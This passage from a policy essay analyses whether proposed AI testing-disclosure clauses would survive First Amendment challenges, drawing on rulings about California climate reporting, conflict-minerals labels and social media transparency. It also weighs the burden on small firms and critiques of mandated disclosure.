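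- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, named after a Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws that qualify for it survive.

The most useful precedent for drafting an AI rule is the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate disclosure laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that the state probably could not make them report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change.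 Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished figures for past emissions from predictions about matters such as future legislation and lawsuits, and from value-laden judgements on a contested subject.

A test score resembles the emissions figures because it is a fact about something the firm has already done. The summary of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires is partly a prediction. A developer challenging SB 53 could therefore cite the climate ruling, though the state could reply that the risks come from the developer's own product. Clause 6 would be easier to defend than that summary. The fields hardest to fill with boilerplate are also the most likely to be upheld. The amendment about contractors' tests is somewhat harder to defend, since the court was wary of making companies report what third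 parties do.

A single required phrase can get part of a disclosure rule struck down. A 2010 law made listed companies disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the war-torn region around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congressional Research Service's *Conflict Minerals and Resource Extraction* notes that an appeals court largely upheld the resulting rules but struck down a requirement to describe some products as "not found to be DRC conflict free". According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Nat'l Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al. v. SEC, et al* (2014), the court considered the label a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for the war. The same court, the D.C. Circuit, reheard the case and reached the same result in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), with one judge dissenting.

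Making Larkfield call its model "dangerous" would carry the same risk, but making it publish "78 correct; the state's threshold is 84" would carry less. The court also suggested in 2014 that the government could compile its own list from the companies' information. Clause 7 follows that suggestion by having the state, not the firm, write the sentence on whether a redaction matters.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. According to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the court thought the state might instead ask whether a company moderated certain categories at all, without making it define them publicly, so a yes-or-no field is again safer than a written explanation.

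The problem remains even if reports are confidential. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another Ninth Circuit decision, against a law that made online services "opine on and mitigate" risks to children. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the reports went to the Attorney General on request and stayed confidential. Clause 2(e) should be easier to defend, because the firm judges only whether to send a notice, and the notice itself contains facts. A court might still consider that judgement too close to a compelled opinion.

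xAI has sued to block California's AB 2013, an AI transparency law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, reasoning that they help the public decide which model to use or rely on (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In March he refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and xAI appealed. His reasoning fits reports on released models better than reports on internal ones, which have no customers.

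None of these recent Californian rulings is final, since each concerned only whether to block a law while the case continues. In the climate case, the court rejected California's argument that disclosure would prevent misleading claims, because the record didn't support it. A legislature should therefore collect its evidence before it votes. A lower court must now decide whether the valid part of the emissions law can survive without the invalid part. The last sentence of clause 8 would make it less likely that one invalid clause would invalidate the rest.

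### Dangerous details and smaller firms

Some results are safe to publish only as a total. Larkfield can safely publish that its model answered 78 of 120 virology questions, but scores for each topic could show someone planning an attack which steps the model would help with and which would need another source. The public should therefore get the total, and the state should also get the breakdown. Arnold and Llerena take such hazards seriously but also point out how much outside experts contributed by analysing the Hugging Face breach in public. A rule that kept every incident secret until officials had finished with it would lose that help.

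The burden on small firms depends on costs that don't shrink with the firm. If following all eight clauses cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million, but 10% for one earning $20 million. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that opponents of the climate laws similarly complained of massive costs, even though those laws covered only companies with revenue above $500 million or $1 billion. The Assembly committee said it added a revenue threshold to SB 53 to protect small start-ups.

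But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with hardly any customers could train a model as capable as Larkfield's, and clause 1 would excuse it from filing a test plan or listing its tests. Such a start-up would not be poor, since training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars. The state could require it to run the minimum tests and pay for them from the pool that pays the evaluators. Larger firms would object to subsidising a competitor, but the subsidy would be small compared with their own testing budgets. The thresholds will need revision in any case, and according to the committee's September 2025 analysis, California's Department of Technology may advise legislators on whom the law should cover.

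### The case against disclosure laws

A more basic objection is that Larkfield's reports might change nothing, however well drafted. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure laws usually fail, whether they concern mortgages, medical treatment or website terms. For a disclosure to work, legislators must choose the right information, firms must present it properly, and the people who receive it must read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found that these steps usually fail. Most people don't want to study an unfamiliar subject before every decision, and each new disclosure competes for attention with all the others. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws anyway, partly because they look cheap and provoke less opposition than direct regulation.

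The usual reply is that an expert authority reads differently from a consumer. A home buyer sees a mortgage form a few times in a lifetime, while having much else to think about. An official overseeing frontier AI would read reports from the same few firms every quarter, could compare them with last year's, and could ask Larkfield why its incident committee meets only twice a month. Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence concerns ordinary people, so it is of little use in predicting how such an official would read.

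Part of their argument still applies, because California's legislature gave up the ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept disclosure, the sort of substitution they describe. Under SB 53, an official who read that a model had scored 91 against a threshold of 84 would have no power to stop its release. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information stays inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They criticise some state laws for restricting what officials may share from developers' internal-use assessments, which may contain the information that matters most to national security.

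Disclosure has sometimes changed what firms do. WilmerHale notes that the Ninth Circuit credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their pollution when accurate readings reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An expert reader therefore answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider only if that reader also has the time and power to act. A state that couldn't provide those would do better to enact only clauses 5 and 6, because confidential notices would go unread, but outsiders could at least count the missing tests, as campaigners did with drug trials.
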